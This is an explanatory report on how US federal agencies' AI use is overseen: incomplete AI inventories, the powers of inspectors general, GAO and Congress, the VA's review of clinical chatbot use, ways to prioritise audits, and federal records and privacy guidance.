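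Agencies also argue that safeguards can exist without appearing in the inventory. This is plausible, particularly for law enforcement, where details of a test might help people evade detection, so a blank field is weak evidence that a safeguard is missing. But an agency with safeguards in place can show the documents to its inspector general in private, so this argument doesn't excuse failing to produce them when an auditor with access asks.

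The claim that a person really decides can be tested in the same way. Suppose an official has to review 300 applications that AI has already summarised. If reading each one properly takes ten minutes, the review should take about 50 hours. If the system's records show that the official finished in five hours, or one minute per application, the official almost certainly relied on the summaries.

The rate at which officials agree with the AI is harder to interpret. They might accept 98% of its recommendations because it is accurate or because they do not check. An auditor can find out which by adding test applications whose summaries contain deliberate errors, such as leaving out a qualification that the résumé clearly states. If officials catch 18 of 20 errors, their review is probably independent, but if they catch only two, the AI is a principal basis for the decision, however the agency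 has classified it.

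## Overseeing agency AI when the records are incomplete

An auditor can plant errors in a tool's summaries only if the agency gives them access to the system. Most people who check agency AI have less access than that, and few can order an agency to change anything.

| Overseer | What they can see | What they can compel | What they do when the inventory is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | The internal inventory, waivers and risk decisions | Safeguards, by labelling a use high-impact | Correct the entry |
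| OMB | Full inventories, including entries withheld from the public | Reports from agencies | Ask for corrections or rewrite the instructions |
| Inspector general | The agency's records, systems and staff | Documents, including from contractors | Recommend changes and publish the findings |
| GAO | Records across most of government | Documents, if necessary by suing | Recommend changes and report to Congress |
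| Congress | What agencies, auditors and witnesses provide | Testimony and documents; changes to laws and budgets | Hold hearings or add reporting duties |
| Courts | Evidence from the parties to a case | Release of records; an end to unlawful practices | Nothing, unless someone sues |
| People who file information requests | Existing records that no exemption covers | Release, by suing | Compare the records with the inventory |
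| Journalists | Published files, leaks and interviews | Nothing | Publish the discrepancy |

The chief AI officer has the quickest remedy, because OMB's M-25-21 lets the officer overturn at any time a colleague's decision that a use is not high-impact. But the officer has to know about the use first, and is also responsible for promoting AI. At a small agency, the officer can be a mid-level manager who is also the chief information officer, so one person may buy a tool, approve its security and judge its risk.

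OMB receives the fullest inventories and checks them against its list of required fields. This check can reveal blank answers, but not AI uses that an agency left out. Members of the public cannot enforce the safeguards, because M-25-21 does not "create rights or obligations for the public". Someone wrongly denied a benefit by an untested system would have to sue under another law or the Constitution.

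Inspectors general can look much more closely at agency AI. Bracken (2026) reports in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* that the tax inspector general found inconsistencies in how the IRS tracks data-quality checks for its high-impact models. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the IRS has hundreds of AI uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

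However, these offices are shrinking. Newhouse (2026), in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*, cites a finding that the average Cabinet department's inspector general office had lost 19% of its staff since the end of 2024. The AI inventory grew by 69% from 2024 to 2025, so there are now roughly twice as many listed uses per inspector general employee. Clearer reporting rules probably account for some of that growth, but auditors still have more entries to check.

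GAO can also fail to get records it has a right to see. In a 2026 review of six agencies, it could not determine how much access DOGE had to their computer systems or whether the team had followed security rules. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*, reports that agencies withheld records and that two of them challenged GAO's authority to investigate. GAO can sue for records, but a lawsuit takes time, and the tools may have changed before it ends.

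Congress can subpoena companies as well as agencies. Nextgov reported that in September 2026 a House panel subpoenaed the heads of Oracle over the rising cost of a health records system for veterans. Such a subpoena could help an investigator when only the vendor knows how a model works.

Information requests can produce only records that exist, and they can return many pages with little information. The ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, posted a large release of documents about DOGE and AI. At least one page is from M-25-21, which OMB had already published. Journalists can sometimes get information sooner. FedManager's *OMB Issuing Updated Guidance on AI Use Cases* describes how FedScoop obtained and reported OMB's inventory instructions while they were still internal.

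Several of these overseers examined the Small Business Administration in 2026. GAO criticised its reporting in May, and later that month a House committee advanced a bill to require a yearly report on the agency's AI. In September its inspector general drew attention to the unlisted fraud-detection pilot. Bracken found a contract, probably for the same project, called "SBA Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp", a title that a search for "AI" would have missed.

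Managers still denied that the pilot was high-impact, and the inspector general could not overrule them. The agency's own chief AI officer could have.

### Chatbots in patient care

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives staff two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, and lets them use both with patient information. The department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) began reviewing their clinical use in October 2025. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found a risk that an auditor would have missed by checking only the uses labelled high-impact.

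VA had not given either chatbot that label, so it did not have to apply the minimum practices to them. Its AI leaders compared the chatbots to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a chatbot writes something new, such as an entry in a patient's medical record, instead of finding existing pages.

The most useful evidence came from an app two employees had built for sharing prompts. The inspectors classified 79 of its 135 prompts as clinical. Of these, 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarising and six for other purposes. Most did much the same job as Ambient AI Scribe, a tool VA was piloting to listen to appointments and draft notes. VA had labelled the scribe high-impact and given it safeguards.

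We cannot tell from these prompts how common clinical use is, because people who share prompts are probably unusually keen on chatbots. VA had no way to measure it either. A discussion site about VA GPT had 10,997 active users in 90 days, but they may not have used the chatbot with patients.

The inspectors took error rates from Asgari and colleagues' study of AI-written clinical notes. About 1.5% of the output was false or invented, and 44% of those errors could have affected diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. If the 1.5% is a share of sentences, that is about seven serious errors per 1,000 sentences. VA's chatbots could do better or worse, depending partly on the prompts, which the department did not centrally evaluate.

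VA's system for reporting medical errors and near misses receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for mentions of AI and found none. This is weak evidence of safety, because the form had no category for AI and the department could not identify which medical records a chatbot had helped write. A nurse who reported a wrong dose in a patient's notes might not know that the error came from a chatbot. VA OIG did not report any case of a chatbot harming a patient.

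VA OIG published an early warning, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 15 January, almost five months before its full report. In response, VA gave its patient safety centre a place on an AI committee and started work on adding an AI category to the error-reporting system. The centre had asked for this category in 2025 but had not received a decision.

VA accepted two of the final report's three recommendations and accepted the other "in principle". It set a target of April 2027 for all three, 15 months after the early warning. Under one recommendation, VA only has to evaluate whether the scribe's safeguards should apply to chatbots, so it could comply without changing the chatbots' label. VA went further in its action plan, promising testing, impact assessments and monitoring when staff use general-purpose chatbots in clinical work.

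One VA leader defended the earlier approach by saying the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". VA OIG acknowledged that this is a fair reading of M-25-21. But OMB also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk, and a chatbot that drafts medical notes needs more of them than one that drafts emails. The sensible solution is to classify each use separately, even when the software is the same.

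The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and documents. They went beyond VA's requirements for its clinicians by having colleagues review their prompts and checking the output against the original material.

### Choosing what to audit

Auditors who check only the uses labelled high-impact can get a misleading failure rate as well as miss individual tools. Suppose an agency has 20 uses that really are high-impact:

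| How the agency recorded them | Uses | Uses missing safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high-impact | 10 | 2 |
| Labelled not high-impact | 4 | 3 |
| Not listed | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 10 |

In this invented example, an auditor who checks every labelled use will miss eight of the ten failures and report a failure rate of 20%, when the true rate is 50%. Relabelling does happen in practice. Das and colleagues saw 44 uses leave the top risk category.

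It is better to rank systems by how much harm they could do and how doubtful their records are. The next table ranks the invented benefits agency's systems this way, scoring potential harm and doubt about the records from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two scores.

| System | What the inventory shows | Harm | Doubt | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face matching for identity checks | Nothing | 5 | 5 | 25 |
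| Ranking of claims for review | Relabelled "not high-impact", with no reason | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Staff chatbot | One line in the commercial file | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Fraud score for claims | High-impact; the auditor has read the test results | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Transcription of phone calls | Nothing | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Form reader built by staff | Pilot | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The auditor, with time for three audits, would choose the face matching, the claim ranking and the chatbot, none of which has a high-impact label. If the auditor checked only uses with that label, they would find only the fraud score.

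The scores are rough guesses, so the auditor should check whether a small change in them would alter the choice. If the chatbot's harm score were 2 instead of 3, its priority would fall to 8, and the fraud score and the transcription would tie for third place. A few interviews could settle whether caseworkers use the chatbot on claims and would cost much less than a full audit.

The doubt score should fall only when the auditor has seen evidence. Otherwise an agency could avoid an audit by filling in the form. A random sample of low-ranked systems is also worth some of the auditor's time, because serious faults in those systems would mean the scoring is wrong.

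### Controls that do not depend on self-reporting

Rankings can't include systems that nobody has found. Agencies could find more of these systems through their ordinary work of buying software, approving its security and running their networks.

**Purchase approval.** By law, the chief information officer at most large agencies must approve every contract for information technology. The officer could withhold approval until the buyer gives an inventory number or states that the product contains no AI. The IRS left contracted tools off its inventory partly because it had not searched its contracts, so this check would probably have caught some of them. The check would miss free tools, software that staff build, and AI that a vendor adds later.

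OMB's *Reinforcing Transparency, Accountability, and Oversight of Federal Technology* (2026) required large civilian agencies to report on their technology contracts every month for six months, with the last report due on 10 October 2026 unless OMB extended the requirement. But the memo does not require them to say whether a contract includes AI. When the chief information officer has delegated approval of a contract, the agency has to report it only if the contract supports online services for the public.

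The same memo tells every agency, including small ones, to ask its vendors how much the agency uses each product and what it pays. An auditor could use those figures to spot a chatbot with thousands of users that has only one line in the inventory. OMB and GSA can request the data, but the memo does not require agencies to publish it.

The main objection is that another approval step would slow purchases that OMB wants agencies to speed up. The delay should be short if the first entry needs only the tool's name, its purpose and a contact. The agency can add the rest before deployment.

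An agency could also refuse security authorisation for a system until each AI function in it has an inventory entry. OMB treats accepting the risks of AI and authorising a system's security as separate processes, so an official can complete one without checking the other. Linking them would take little extra work, since the inventory form already asks about authorisation. But this works only if agencies enforce the authorisation requirement, and the Agriculture Department had started 73 of its 82 operational uses without authorisation.

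**Automatic discovery.** Network logs can show which computers have contacted known AI services, and a software scan can find installed AI products. Agencies already have to log significant activity on their networks. CyberScoop reports that OMB replaced the 2021 logging rules in 2026, partly to reduce bureaucracy.

Suppose the logs show that 300 computers contacted a chatbot the agency has not approved. This is good evidence of unsanctioned use, but it doesn't show whether staff asked for a recipe or pasted in claimants' medical files. The logs would also miss personal phones and might not distinguish use of an AI feature from use of the rest of an approved product. Reading what staff typed would reveal more, but it would intrude on their privacy and might drive them to use their own devices. It is safer to start with the names of the services and the number of computers that contacted them,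 then interview the offices concerned.

**Incident reporting.** Reports of harm can reveal a tool missing from an inventory. The VA case shows that adding an "AI" box to the reporting form is not enough, because staff have to know that AI was involved. The department plans to train them to recognise such cases, but marking records that a chatbot helped write would also help. VA OIG cites health-care guidance that recommends voluntary reporting with identities concealed, which should reduce staff's fear of blame. Such reports are useful as leads but cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

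**Permanent numbers and change logs.** OMB already forbids agencies to reuse the ID number of a retired AI use, but lets them delete the numbers from the public file. Publishing the numbers would take almost no effort. Gaps in the sequence could reveal how many uses an agency has withheld, but agencies could prevent this by assigning the numbers at random.

Das and colleagues also recommend keeping every version of an entry, giving a reason for each reclassification and distinguishing between kinds of missing answers. With a change log, the public could see when an agency dropped a high-impact label and why. The log would not reveal uses the agency never listed.

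Small agencies could manage some of these controls more easily than others. The 11 small agencies that Brookings counted in the 2025 inventory reported only 60 uses in total, so numbering the uses and saving old versions takes a few hours. But searching a network takes specialist staff they may not have. A larger agency could run the searches for them, which seems fairer than excusing small agencies or giving them the same duties as Veterans Affairs.

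### When AI use leaves no record

Auditors usually rely on documents, but in August 2026 the National Archives advised agencies that using AI does not by itself create a federal record, meaning a document that agencies must preserve by law. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains how to decide what to keep.

Material counts as a record only if someone at the agency, or a contractor, made or received it, and it is worth preserving as evidence of the agency's work or for the information in it. Agencies should consider whether staff relied on it in a decision, used it for official business, shared it or put it in an agency system.

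| Material | Likely status |
|---|---|
| A prompt saved in an agency system and shared for official work | Record |
| An AI meeting summary that staff circulate | Record |
| An AI answer saved in an agency system and used for official business | Record |
| A log of prompts that an employee keeps only to jog their memory | Personal file |
| Rough notes that nobody else sees or relies on | Not a record |
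| Text that stays on an outside company's chatbot service | Not necessarily a record |

Suppose a caseworker pastes a benefit claim into a chatbot, reads the summary and refuses the claim. If the summary influenced the decision, the agency should probably keep it. But the caseworker may regard it as rough notes and close the window. An auditor would then find a refusal letter but no record that AI was used. The auditor could then find it impossible to tell whether a person really made the decision, which determines whether many uses are high-impact.

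Agencies may not keep even proper records for long. The National Archives explains that they can destroy some AI materials, which it calls "transitory", when they no longer need them, and others, which it calls "intermediary", once staff have created the next version. An agency could therefore destroy an AI draft after an official edits it, even though comparing the draft with the edited version is the best way to see what the official changed.

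Agencies have good reasons not to keep every record. GenAI.mil users sent more than 57 million prompts in about five months, and most were probably of no lasting interest. Storing them all would cost money and create a large collection of sensitive information for hackers to steal.

But agencies can keep more than the minimum. The National Archives gives the example of saving the prompts staff use to find documents for an information request, because the agency may later have to explain the search. The same reasoning applies to a benefit refusal that someone might appeal. An agency could save the prompt and the answer whenever AI contributes to a decision about a named person, and keep them at least until the appeal deadline has passed. Will notes that each agency is mainly responsible for deciding what counts as a record, so auditors should ask for its policy before they ask for logs.

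### Gaps in the privacy guidance

Auditors also need a standard to judge agencies against, and OMB's guidance on privacy is incomplete. OMB tells agencies to update their privacy policies for AI but does not list the types of privacy risk they should consider. In March 2026, GAO compared the guidance with the concerns of 12 experts, who named ten privacy risks, including the exposure of personal information in the data that AI uses.

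The experts also identified 13 challenges in protecting privacy, ten of which GAO thought OMB could address in guidance. OMB had fully addressed two, the shortage of skilled staff and the difficulty of protecting privacy as AI use expands. It had partly addressed the other eight, and these are three examples:

- OMB requires agencies to test high-impact AI but does not explain how to avoid exposing sensitive data during the tests.
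- Its purchasing rules require privacy terms in contracts, but it has no clear equivalent for AI that agencies build themselves.
- It has not set standard measures of how well an AI system protects privacy.

GAO counted a challenge as partly addressed if the guidance covered any aspect of it, so the eight challenges in that group could include both small and large gaps. GAO also compared documents, not what agencies do, so the two good results do not show that agencies have enough skilled staff.

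An inspector general can still check whether an impact assessment discusses privacy, but has no OMB list for checking whether it covers the right risks. GAO recommended that OMB fill the gaps by issuing new guidance or helping agencies share what they know. OMB did not comment on the draft.

### Defence and intelligence

The controls above are weakest for defense and intelligence agencies, where the stakes may be highest. The Pentagon files no AI inventory and is exempt from OMB's monthly contract reports, and OMB only encourages intelligence agencies to adopt its safeguards.

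Other policies govern national security systems, which M-25-21 does not cover. OMB points to a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI and a set of ethical principles for intelligence agencies. These documents can guide the people who build and run the systems, but outsiders have no list of uses to check against them.

The Pentagon must publish waivers for its other high-impact AI, which provides a little more information. Even if it withholds a use from the public, it must publish how many uses have waivers and how many practices it has waived for each. Those numbers could show whether waivers are becoming more common, without revealing what the systems do.

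Inspectors general and congressional committees can examine classified systems, though the law lets the defence secretary block an inspector general's audit on national security grounds. If that happens, the inspector general must be able to tell Congress. GAO has also worked from a classified list of Pentagon AI activities, so auditors can sometimes see records that are kept from the public. Nextgov's September 2026 list of new technology bills included one on monitoring how agencies use AI under Section 702, which allows surveillance of foreigners abroad.

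A civilian audit may also improve oversight of the military. VA shares its error-reporting system with the Defense Health Agency, which runs military hospitals. If the two agencies add a category for AI, they could start collecting reports about AI in military hospitals, whose tools are not listed in any public inventory.
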